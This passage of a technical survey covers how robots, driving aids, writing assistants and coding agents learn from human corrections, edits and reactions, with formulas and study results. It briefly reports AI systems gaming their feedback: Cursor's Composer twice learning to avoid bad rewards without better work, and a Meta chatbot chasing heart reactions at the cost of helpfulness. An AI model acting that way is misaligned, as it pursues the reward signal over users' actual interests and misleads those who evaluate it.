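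A second study, with twelve people, compared updating all the weights with updating only one. In simulation, a person who tended to pull the arm towards their body had to correct it in 3.56 time steps on average under the one-feature rule, compared with 5.24 when every weight changed. With real people the results were mixed. The one-feature rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what the arm had learned. When both the cup's angle and its height needed correcting, the final weights were also more accurate. But when only the height was wrong, the arm learned the height less accurately than with the ordinary rule. Losey and colleagues don't explain why. An accidental tilt may sometimes have been the largest change, so the arm didn't update the height weight at all. The two rules did not differ significantly in how long people spent correcting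 the arm or how much force they used.

Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that corrections are often connected. For example, someone might push the mug up to clear a vase and then down again on the other side. The two pushes suggest opposite preferences about height if interpreted separately, but together they show that the person wants the mug to pass over the vase.

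### Slight improvements to rankings and text

The same update works outside robotics. Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced it as coactive learning, for systems that propose something and get back an improved version. For example, a search engine shows a ranking, and the user skips four results and clicks the fifth. The software then treats a ranking with that result on top as the improvement. A writing assistant gets an improved text whenever the user edits a draft. In each case, the weights shift by the difference in features between the improved version and the proposed one. Losey and colleagues point out that their rule becomes the same as this one if the corrected path is the planned path with a single point moved.

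Coactive learning comes with a guarantee that doesn't require the user to supply the best answer. Let $U(y)=w^*\cdot\phi(y)$ be the true value of output $y$ to the user. In round $t$, the system shows the output $y_t$ that scores highest under its current weights, the user returns $\bar y_t$, and the best possible output is $y_t^*$. The improvement only has to close some fraction $\kappa$ of the gap to the best:

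$$U(\bar y_t)-U(y_t)\ \ge\ \kappa\,\big(U(y_t^*)-U(y_t)\big)-s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is slack for rounds in which the user does worse than that. Regret is the average amount by which the system's outputs fall short of the best. If the weights start at zero and no two outputs differ by more than $D$ in their features, then after $T$ rounds

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U(y_t^*)-U(y_t)\big)\ \le\ \frac{D\,\|w^*\|}{\kappa\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{\kappa T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t .$$

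Since $y_t$ had the highest score under the current weights, the update can't have a positive inner product with those weights. Their squared length therefore grows by at most $D^2$ per round, and after $T$ rounds their length is at most $D\sqrt T$. Every real improvement adds to the inner product of the learned weights and the true ones, which can't exceed the product of their lengths. The total improvement is therefore at most $D\|w^*\|\sqrt T$, and dividing by $\kappa T$ gives the bound.

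Suppose $D\|w^*\|=1$, so that no two outputs differ in value by more than 1. If the user always supplies the best version, the bound falls to 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. It falls only to 0.1 in that time if the user closes just a tenth of the gap, and is uninformative for the first 100 rounds. Small improvements are therefore enough eventually, but they may take more rounds than most people spend with an assistant.

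The slack term accounts for users who don't correct mediocre output. If someone always accepts drafts that are 0.2 below the best, the improvement is zero, the slack is $0.2\kappa$ in every round, and the bound never falls below 0.2. The weights don't change either, because there is no difference between the draft and the user's version to learn from. Coactive learning can therefore bring the system up to what the user will tolerate, but it doesn't guarantee anything better.

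The guarantee also requires the value to be linear in known features and the system to always find its highest-scoring output, but robot planners generally find only a locally best path. For text, the right features are hard to list in advance, which is one reason some methods infer a written description of the user's preferences instead of feature weights.

A correction can be even smaller than an edited draft. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc et al., 2025) uses directional cues such as "more to the left" to guide a robot's exploration. In a simulated billiards game, it took a fifth as many cues as good-or-bad scores to speed up learning by the same amount. A program supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well people judge directions.

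### When the reason isn't on the list

All of these methods choose among objectives built from known features. Suppose someone pushes the mug sideways and slightly up to keep it away from a vase, but the arm's features cover only height and the laptop. Because the push raises the mug, the arm infers that the person prefers it higher. More corrections of the same kind would strengthen that inference.

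A person may push a robot arm for a reason that the robot's set of possible objectives doesn't include. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) observes that such a push is a poor way of achieving any objective the robot can represent. For example, if the person had wanted the robot to hold a mug higher, they could have pushed straight up with less effort. The robot in the paper treats these inefficient corrections as less relevant and learns less from them. The paper reports that this reduced unintended learning in a study where people corrected a real arm.

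In the exponential formula, a lower $\beta$ means learning less. In the wheelchair example, a stop raised the probability of a cautious user from 50% to 86% with $\beta=1$. With $\beta=0.1$, the same stop would raise it only to 54%, so the chair would hardly change its behaviour.

This keeps the robot from learning some wrong lessons, but it doesn't teach the right one. The arm's model still has no feature for the vase, so the person will have to push again next time unless someone adds it. Either a missing feature or an unsteady hand can produce a low $\beta$, so a robot might learn least from the users who find it hardest to correct. A correction can also fit a known feature perfectly but have another reason, as when the wheelchair user steers left to greet a neighbour, and the robot then has no evidence that its inference is wrong.

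Combining several kinds of feedback can help, because a stop and a push may rule out different objectives. But *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that a robot learning from several kinds needs either prior information about the tasks people have in mind or reinforcement learning to find the best path. Jeon and colleagues' formula relies on prior information, so the engineer still has to anticipate what people might care about.

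### Learning each driver's speeds

The speed-control function that Schwager and colleagues tested in 2026 learns speeds for particular places on a route instead of inferring an objective. They chose this approach because earlier recordings showed that drivers consistently intervened in certain curves but left similar curves alone. A single weight for speed in curves would have applied the correction to curves where the driver was content. The drivers may have been reacting to something other than the shape of the road, such as a hedge blocking the view. Learning place by place can handle this without identifying the hedge, but it gives the car nothing to use on a new road.

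The algorithm makes two allowances for how people correct a car. Like Expert Intervention Learning, it assumes that people react late, so it extends each pedal intervention backwards by half its length, up to three seconds. It also assumes that drivers overreact, so it averages the driver's speed with the function's speed and then smooths the result. If the function drives at 80 km/h and the driver speeds up to 100, the next drive uses 90. A driver who wanted 90 is satisfied, while one who wanted 100 can press the gas again and get 95. When drivers change the set speed with the lever, the function adopts the new speed directly.

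Schwager and colleagues tested the adaptive function with 43 regular users of driver assistance in a moving-platform simulator. The route was a 4.5 km rural road that took about three and a half minutes to drive. Each person first drove it three times with the ordinary function, twice with interventions and once without, and then did the same with the adaptive function, which had already learned from their second drive.

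| | Ordinary function | Adaptive function |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of time with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share of time with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| Share of time with either | 54.7% | 23.0% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The fall in set-speed changes is overstated, however, because the researchers counted only new changes for the adaptive function, not those carried over from earlier drives. A function that remembered the last set speed would show a similar drop. The pedal figures, which fell by nearly half, are a better test of the algorithm.

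The ratings don't depend on how interventions are counted, and 40 of the 43 drivers rated the adaptive function's speeds higher than the ordinary function's. But everyone drove the ordinary function first, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the road and the simulator. Participants also knew that the functions adjusted to their preferences in some way, though not how the two differed, and they all worked for the same organisation. Two learning drives per person were too few to show whether interventions would eventually stop.

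Six drivers gave the adaptive function a lower overall rating, and several people said they preferred its speeds but disliked not knowing why it drove as it did. Others had intervened by accident and were irritated at having to correct what the car learned from it. The algorithm treated every intervention as deliberate. The researchers propose classifying the reasons for interventions on real roads and learning only from those that recur over several drives.

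Recurring interventions can still teach a car something its designers would reject. The adaptive function could exceed the legal speed limit where a driver had pressed the gas, while the ordinary function always kept to it. Jeon and colleagues warn that learning from users takes control away from designers, who may need to set fixed limits in safety-critical systems such as cars.

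## Learning from edits to text

When someone edits a writing assistant's draft, the log contains two complete versions of the text. Researchers either ask a language model to describe what the edit suggests about the user, or train the assistant's own model directly on the two versions, rather than comparing the versions' features as coactive learning does.

### Describing the preference in words

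The approach that uses descriptions goes back to Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. They call the general set-up PRELUDE and their algorithm for it CIPHER. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an encyclopedia article, gets two paragraphs and turns them into bullet points. CIPHER handles each request like this:

1. It converts the request, including the article, into a vector (a list of numbers that represents the content) and finds the past requests with the most similar vectors.
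2. A language model merges the preferences stored with those requests into one description.
3. The assistant writes a draft using this description.
4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
5. If the edit is larger than a set threshold, the language model writes down the preference that best explains it, such as "bullet points, brief". If not, CIPHER keeps the description from step 2.
6. CIPHER stores the description with the vector.

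Without the threshold, the language model would have to explain edits that changed almost nothing. It would infer from them that the user has no preferences, when in fact the description of those preferences had worked.

The language model itself never changes. Gao and colleagues avoid retraining it because training a separate model for every user would be expensive, and because further training can invalidate the results of safety tests run before a model's release. Users can also read a written description of their preferences and correct it.

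In tests of CIPHER, GPT-4 played the user and had a hidden preference for each kind of document, such as news articles retold for young children and film reviews written as questions and answers. The assistant didn't know which kind of document it was working on. GPT-4 first checked whether a draft met the preference and edited the draft only if it didn't, because without this check GPT-4 changed even drafts that were already fine.

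The researchers measured edit cost, meaning how much the user changed, by the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. The totals over 200 documents were:

| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
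| CIPHER, best version | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Assistant knows the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. These figures are for the best of four versions on each task, and the best version differed between tasks, but all four needed less editing than an assistant that learned nothing. Using a single description of the user's preferences for all documents did worse on summaries than not learning. An assistant that has learned to write for children and does so when summarizing a scientific abstract gives the user more to undo than one that has learned nothing.

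In a small test with people, seven raters also compared CIPHER's summaries with those of an assistant that had similar past edits in its prompt. The majority preferred CIPHER's in 73% of 15 pairs. Three other people edited summaries and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. The researchers told these three which preference to edit for, so their edits show how well the summaries fitted that preference. The test doesn't show whether CIPHER can work out what people want from their own edits.

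### Better descriptions, or just examples

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROSE, a method meant to make descriptions of a user's preferences more precise. PROSE writes a text from its current description, compares it with the user's text and revises the description, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts and drops those that the user's other texts don't support.

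PROSE learns from texts that users write from scratch, not from their edits to drafts. The researchers object to learning from edits because accepting a draft doesn't show whether it met 65% or all of a user's preferences, and because a draft influences what its editor writes.

Each method's score measured how well its texts fitted the preferences of a simulated user. On a scale where 0 is an assistant with no information about the user and 100 is one that knows the true preferences, CIPHER averaged about 40 and PROSE about 73 across four language models. Like PROSE, CIPHER had to learn from finished texts, which it wasn't designed to do. An assistant that simply had the user's earlier texts in its prompt reached about 84, and adding PROSE's description to those texts raised this only to 88. A description is easier to read than the examples and takes up about a tenth of the prompt, but it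 loses some of what they contain. Sixteen people compared the combination with the examples alone and preferred the combination 69% of the time.

A wrong description can also do lasting harm, since the assistant may retrieve it repeatedly. *Promptile* (2026) lets users correct the stored preferences. The system suggests fragments of earlier preferences for a new prompt. If a user repeatedly rewrites a fragment, the system keeps the user's wording, and if they often reject one in similar situations, it lowers that fragment's priority.

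### Three ways to train on one edit

Misra and colleagues, who include two of CIPHER's developers, change the model instead of its prompt. They describe three ways to train it on the same log of $n$ edits, where $x$ is the request, $y$ is the assistant's draft and $y'$ is the user's version.

Supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for text, treats the user's version as a target. It maximises

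$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log \pi(y'_i\mid x_i)$$

and makes no use of the draft.

DPO treats the two versions as a preference pair, with $y'$ as the preferred option $y^{+}$ and the draft $y$ as $y^{-}$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that wrote the drafts.

Reinforcement learning uses only the draft and its edit cost $c_i$. A network $f$ learns to predict the cost of any draft, and the policy then minimises

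$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y)\big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence keeps the policy close to the old model.

Since $f$ may be wrong about unfamiliar drafts, the theoretical version uses the highest cost consistent with the data. Computing this cost is impractical for a real language model, so the paper includes an analysis of this version but no experiments with it.

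Suppose a user changes "Dear Mr Brown" to "Hi Tom" at the top of an otherwise good email. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the whole edited email. DPO teaches it to prefer the edited version to the original. Reinforcement learning teaches it that the draft needed about three changes, but not what they were or where.

### What the theory assumes about users

To analyse these methods, Misra and colleagues need a model of how people edit. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy, which keeps the expected edit cost low without straying too far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The balance assumption is

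$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

This assumption makes DPO work. Suppose the ideal policy writes a particular bulleted summary nine times as often as a particular summary in paragraphs. Users shown the paragraphs must then be nine times as likely to turn them into the bullets as users shown the bullets are to do the reverse. If the current assistant writes the paragraphs four times as often as the bullets, the log will contain 36 edits towards bullets for every edit towards paragraphs. DPO with $\beta=1$ multiplies this 36 by the current assistant's ratio of bullets to paragraphs, 1/4, and recovers the correct ratio of nine.

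The researchers also assume that a user who sees any draft has at least some probability $\gamma$ of producing the best possible version. Together, the two assumptions imply that editing always brings texts closer to the ideal. If $q\circ\pi$ is the distribution of texts after users have edited the output of $\pi$, then

$$\|q\circ\pi-\pi^*\|_{\text{TV}}\le(1-\gamma)\,\|\pi-\pi^*\|_{\text{TV}},$$

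where the total variation distance $\|\cdot\|_{\text{TV}}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same text.

To show that such users can exist, Misra and colleagues give the strange example of a user who produces the best version with a certain probability and otherwise picks any version at random, whatever the draft was. Real edits depend heavily on the draft. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) compared 24,220 translations that people had corrected at Amazon with the original drafts, which came from an older translation system, and with fresh translations by a newer model. The corrected version was closer to the old draft in 55% of cases and closer to the new translation in only 24%. People had fixed parts of the draft and kept the rest of its wording.

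### What each bound depends on

For supervised fine-tuning, Misra and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall is at most

$$\epsilon+O\big((1-\gamma)\,D(\pi_{\text{ref}},\pi^*)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ now stands for its lowest value over all requests and $D$ is the average distance between the assistant that wrote the drafts and the ideal policy. More data reduce $\epsilon$ but not the second term. If $D$ is 0.8 and users produce the best version 90% of the time, the second term is proportional to 0.08. If they do so only 10% of the time, it is proportional to 0.72, even with unlimited data, because the model learns to write texts that users have only partly fixed.

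DPO has no such floor, so with enough pairs its shortfall can become arbitrarily small for any $\gamma$. But it relies on the balance assumption, and it needs more pairs if the log contains little information about the texts that the new policy might write. The bound for reinforcement learning doesn't need the balance assumption. The amount of data it requires depends on how rarely the old assistant wrote the kind of text that the ideal policy favours, and on how complicated the cost function is.

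All three bounds measure the shortfall in edit cost plus a penalty for deviating from the old model, so they can't show that users are satisfied in any way that edit cost doesn't capture.

### Strong and weak users

The experiments use the summaries and emails from PRELUDE, with language models again in the role of the user. A strong user edits a draft to meet all their preferences for that kind of document. A weak user edits for only some of those preferences each time, for example by turning a summary into bullet points without fixing the tone. Both would be happy with the same ideal text.

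Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set. They then tested every model with a strong user on 200 new documents. The table shows the average edit cost divided by the length of the draft, so a value of 1 means the user made as many changes as the draft had tokens.

| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
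|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing a policy online | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, fine-tuning did much better than DPO when trained on data from strong users, and somewhat worse when trained on data from weak users. The theory explains half of this reversal. Copying a strong user's version works because it is close to ideal, but a weak user's version still has most of the draft's faults, so a model that copies it leaves the strong test user with almost as much work as before. DPO only requires the user's version to be better than the draft, so even a partial fix is enough.

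The theory doesn't explain why DPO did better with data from weak users than from strong users, since $\gamma$ doesn't appear in its bound. With data from strong users, DPO did worse than no training. One possible reason is that DPO and the combined loss often produced models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off such repetitions, but the user may still have had to edit the remaining text heavily.

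The reversal is also less certain than it looks in the table. Fine-tuning on weak users' summaries gave very different results from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.19. When the researchers tested the same models with another language model as the user, fine-tuning and DPO scored about the same on weak users' data, at 0.77 and 0.78. On emails, DPO was ahead with both kinds of data. The most consistent result is that partial edits make poor targets for summaries, since fine-tuning did far worse on weak users' data with either test user.

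The combined loss gave the best summaries by a wide margin. DPO optimizes only the difference in likelihood between the two versions, and it can increase this difference while making both less likely. Adding the fine-tuning loss pushes up the probability of the user's version. However, the combination didn't improve emails when trained on weak users' data, perhaps because the researchers had chosen the weight between the two losses using a measure that doesn't predict edit cost well.

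### Letting new edits choose the policy

An engineer with a log of edits usually doesn't know how thorough the users were, and so can't tell which row of the table to trust. Misra and colleagues suggest keeping all three trained policies and letting the next users' edits decide. In round $t$, the system uses the policy with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}.$$

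$C(\pi)$ is the policy's total edit cost so far, and $N(\pi)$ is the number of times the system has used it. The first term is the average edit cost. The second favors policies the system has rarely tried, so that one unlucky draft doesn't rule a policy out.

Choosing online was not the best method in any column of the table, because it spends some of its 200 rounds testing worse policies. It does protect against a bad choice. In its worst column, it fell only 0.159 behind the best method, compared with 0.87 for DPO and 0.58 for fine-tuning, and it could switch to DPO on the emails where the combined loss failed. The combined loss was effectively tied with it, at 0.161. The two were also close with the other test user, at 0.086 for choosing online and 0.096 for the combined loss.

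### Edits by professional translators

Misra and colleagues leave a study with human participants to future work. The best evidence from human edits comes from translation, where professionals routinely correct machine drafts before publication.

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, trained a language model on 7,000 corrected translations into German and 9,290 into Russian. They found that supervised fine-tuning on the corrected versions also made the model more likely to produce the faulty drafts, although this training didn't include the drafts. A draft and its correction share most of their words, so making one more likely tends to make the other more likely too.

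The researchers then checked how often the model gave the corrected version a higher probability than the draft:

| | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| After fine-tuning, then a combined loss | 69.3% | 68.4% |

The preference part of the combined loss was a variant of DPO that targets a fixed gap between the two versions instead of an ever larger one. Used alone, it failed on Russian, because the original model often translated its instructions and ignored the text, and a loss that only ranks two translations doesn't teach a model to produce either. Fine-tuning fixed that, and the combined loss then moved the model away from the drafts' mistakes. Fine-tuning followed by the combined loss gave the best translations overall, but the gains over fine-tuning alone were small. One automatic quality score rose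 from 95.6 to 95.9 out of 100 for German and from 95.3 to 95.9 for Russian, and no people rated the results.

Dhaipule and colleagues had a harder problem, because their translators had corrected an older system and the model they wanted to improve already translated better than the corrected versions in most respects. The corrections were still better in a few, such as using the conversational Hindi that the company's style guide requires. Neither of the usual methods helped much. Fine-tuning raised the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks by 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4.

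Their own method, StalePO, doesn't treat the correction as a target. Let $y^{+}$ be the corrected version, $y^{-}$ the old draft and $y_b$ the new model's own translation, and let $r(y)$ measure how much more likely training has made $y$. Leaving out one detail, the method minimises

$$\sigma\big(r(y^{+})\big)-\sigma\big(r(y^{+})-r(y^{-})\big)+\lambda\max\!\left(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi(y_b\mid x)}\right).$$

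The first term makes the corrected version less likely. The second makes the old draft even less likely, so the model learns from the difference between them. The third stops the model from losing its own translation. This description omits a term in $r$ that limits how far the model's predictions may shift at each word.

The share of Hindi translations that passed every check rose by 14.9 points, as judged by a language model. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a rise of 13.8 points. Removing the limit on each word reduced the gain to 7.4 points, and removing the third term as well reduced it to 0.6. However, the judge also counted more accuracy errors, partly because the translation model now simplified some things it shouldn't have. For Turkish, where the researchers hadn't selected the corrections for style, the gain was 4.6 points.

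These results suggest that the best way to use an edit depends on which model wrote the draft. If the current model wrote it, the corrected text may be worth copying. Once a better model has replaced that one, the same correction mainly shows which mistakes to avoid.

### What edit cost leaves out

CIPHER's evaluation, the three bounds and the online choice of a policy all treat a longer edit as a sign of a worse draft. It's easy to find edits for which this is wrong:

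| What the user does | Edit cost | What was wrong with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Changes "we can accept your offer" to "we cannot accept your offer" | 1 word | It said the opposite of what the user meant |
| Adds 60 words about a phone call that morning | 60 words | Nothing the assistant could have known about |
| Moves a 50-word paragraph to the end | Up to 100 words | The order |
| Checks a figure for twenty minutes and corrects it | 1 word | A factual error |

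The last two rows show that edit cost is also a poor measure of effort, because moving a paragraph has a high edit cost but takes only a few seconds. An assistant that learns from edit cost alone would try harder to avoid the second case than the first.

The simulated users could hardly reveal this problem, because they edited drafts only to meet a fixed list of preferences about style and format and had no phone calls to report. With such users, a longer edit usually does mean the draft missed more preferences.

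Even in PRELUDE, edit cost was only loosely related to how well an assistant knew the user's preferences. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave assistants different subsets of the user's true preferences and measured how closely each subset matched the full set. This match had a correlation of −0.43 with edit cost, so edit cost tended to fall as assistants knew more, but most of the variation had other causes. Edit cost varied partly because a language model words its text differently each time, even with the same preferences, and partly because some of the preferences, such as "clear", describe what the model does anyway. In the researchers' own benchmark, where users wrote their texts from scratch, the distance between the assistant's text and the user's barely correlated with a similar measure of match (−0.11). Scores from a language model that judged whether the text met each preference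 correlated much more strongly, at 0.73.

Dhaipule and colleagues found that distance from human corrections can rank methods in the wrong order. The fine-tuned model produced the translations closest to the corrections. StalePO's translations passed the most quality checks, even though they were further from the corrections than the untrained model's. Nobody edited the new translations, so this isn't quite a test of edit cost, but it is a reason not to estimate a new model's edit cost by comparing its output with corrections of an old model's output.

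A simple precaution is to sort edits by type before learning from them. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that plans outreach and drafts emails, has a language model summarise the user's changes to each email only if they concern format or style. The system learns from a user replacing "Best regards" with "Thanks", but not from a corrected date. This keeps one-off factual corrections out of the user's profile, but it would also miss a lasting preference about content, such as that of a user who changes every proposed Friday meeting to another day because they never work on Fridays.

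## Updating deployed assistants from accepted, rejected and undone work

A company can retrain a model while people use it, instead of learning from out-of-date corrections as StalePO does. The company releases a version, records how people react, trains on their reactions and releases the next version. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, does this with two of its models.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

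Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and the next change is sometimes impossible to predict, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

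Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the idea with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if $p$ is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. To move the threshold to another value $\tau$, the engineer sets the reward to $1-\tau$ for an acceptance and $-\tau$ for a rejection, which makes the expected reward $p-\tau$. The engineer can't learn from users' reactions what $\tau$ should be. At 25%, Cursor tolerates up to three interruptions for each useful suggestion, and a programmer who is easily distracted might want far fewer.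 Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. If they had previously accepted 30 out of every 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Jain gives no error bars and doesn't describe how Cursor compared the two models.

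Training on rejections also requires a rule for what counts as one. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of this kind of training, which logs a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. This rule also logs a rejection when a user spends more than ten seconds reading a long suggestion. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) counts dismissed and ignored suggestions separately. It reports that, with the model unchanged, dismissals per user fell by 22.4% when the editor stopped repeating suggestions that users had ignored. Users had made those dismissals because of the repetition, but a model trained on them would have learned that the suggestions themselves were bad.

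### Why the reactions have to be fresh

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. If $R(s,a)$ is the reward for suggestion $a$ in situation $s$, training moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

The update makes suggestions with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. It must average over suggestions from the model being updated.

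Unlike RLIF, Cursor's method for training Tab is on-policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the reactions took one and a half to two hours. Reactions to an older version are less useful for training. Suppose one version adds a comment above every function, users keep rejecting the comments, and the next version mostly stops adding them. Training the next version on the old log would keep suppressing comments, even where a programmer would welcome one. The log would also contain few examples of whatever the new version suggests instead.

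### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and makes larger changes to a program. Most of its reinforcement learning doesn't involve users at all. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model practises on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and earns rewards for the quality of its solutions. But it's much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out. In March 2026 they described a second kind of training that uses real reactions:

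1. Cursor's editor logs how users respond to the current version, until the company has billions of tokens of interactions.
2. Software turns these responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates from the rewards how to change the model's weights, and updates them.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests that should reveal whether it has become worse at anything. They include CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
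5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and the next round begins.

One round takes about five hours. The tests matter because the update is based on what users happened to do that day, and a change that users like on short tasks could make the model worse at long ones. But a fixed set of tasks can't reveal every change in behaviour, and Composer twice learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

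Jackson and colleagues also say that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches. A programmer may complain because the agent made a mistake, but also because they described the task badly or changed their mind. Averaging over many reactions reduces this noise in proportion to the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. If 10% of requests lead to a dissatisfied follow-up and an update lowers this to 9.7%, detecting the change reliably would take about 155,000 requests with each version.

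### What the A/B test shows

In an A/B test, a company gives two versions to different groups of users at the same time. For Composer 1.5, Cursor reports the following changes from this training:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These are Cursor's own figures, given without error bars, starting rates or numbers of users. A test at Meta shows how uncertain such figures can be, even with a large sample. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to attract heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. With a million prompts for each version, one new version raised the rate by 9.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7% to 18.7%. Dissatisfied follow-ups are surely more common than hearts,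 and Cursor has a great many users, so its figures may well be precise, but nobody outside the company can check them.

Even if the figures are precise, they don't show what improved. Users may have complained less because the agent answered faster. The first two measures are probably also close to what the rewards were based on. If so, they mainly confirm that the training worked as designed. An independent review of the code would be better evidence that it had improved.

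### Reverted code

When a user undoes an agent's change, they have usually seen the result, so an undo is a more considered rejection than letting a suggestion expire after ten seconds. Treated as a preference pair, an undo ranks the earlier code above the agent's version. But if the user had asked for a bug fix, the preferred code still contains the bug, which they presumably still want fixed. A model trained on many such pairs, with no reward for finishing the task, would learn to change as little as possible.

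Companies measure undone work indirectly, by how much of the agent's code survives. Cursor's figure for persistent edits counts a revert as a failure, but presumably also counts later rewrites made for unrelated reasons. It also counts code that nobody has looked at as a success, and the kept lines in *SWE-chat* are ambiguous in the same way.

Microsoft measures how many accepted characters remain after two set periods. When it tested a newer Copilot model together with changes to the editor, dismissed suggestions per user fell by 10%, but the number of retained characters also fell. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The two measures can still disagree, because a model can reduce dismissals by suggesting less, which may also leave the user less to keep.

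Measuring whether an edit survives takes time, but training needs fresh data. Composer's users typically react within an hour of an edit, according to Jackson and colleagues, so a five-hour loop can use those reactions. If a colleague reviews the code a week later and removes the edit, Cursor may have released more than thirty new versions by then. The removal is better evidence about the edit than the user's behavior in the first hour, but the model that made the edit has already been replaced. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to increasingly work for hours without supervision, and they expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as a result, because users will judge a finished result.

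### Complaints and rephrased requests

Users of chat assistants mostly react in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts negative reactions by whether the user rephrases the request, says that the answer is wrong, explains how to correct it or asks for something that was missing. Such reactions are common in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify WildChat's user messages. Users tried again and added some feedback in 26.5% of messages, repeated the request without adding anything in another 4.8%, and gave praise in only 1.25%.

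These shares depend on software that often misclassifies users' messages. Liu and colleagues annotated 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini. The model detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Some messages are hard for anyone to classify. For example, "Now make it shorter" can be a complaint about a long answer or the next step the user had planned.

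The simplest way to train on reactions is to make answers that drew praise more likely and those that drew complaints less likely. The loss is much like the one Xia and colleagues used for desirable and undesirable robot actions. Liu and colleagues tried this on two small models. Mistral improved on most measures, but Vicuna, the stronger of the two, barely changed on an easy test and got worse on a harder one.

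Praise was a particularly poor target. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in one of the two collections many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its rules and congratulated it when it did. Meta's users often gave heart reactions at the end of a conversation, and after training on them the chatbot said goodbye more often. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

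### Using what the complaint says

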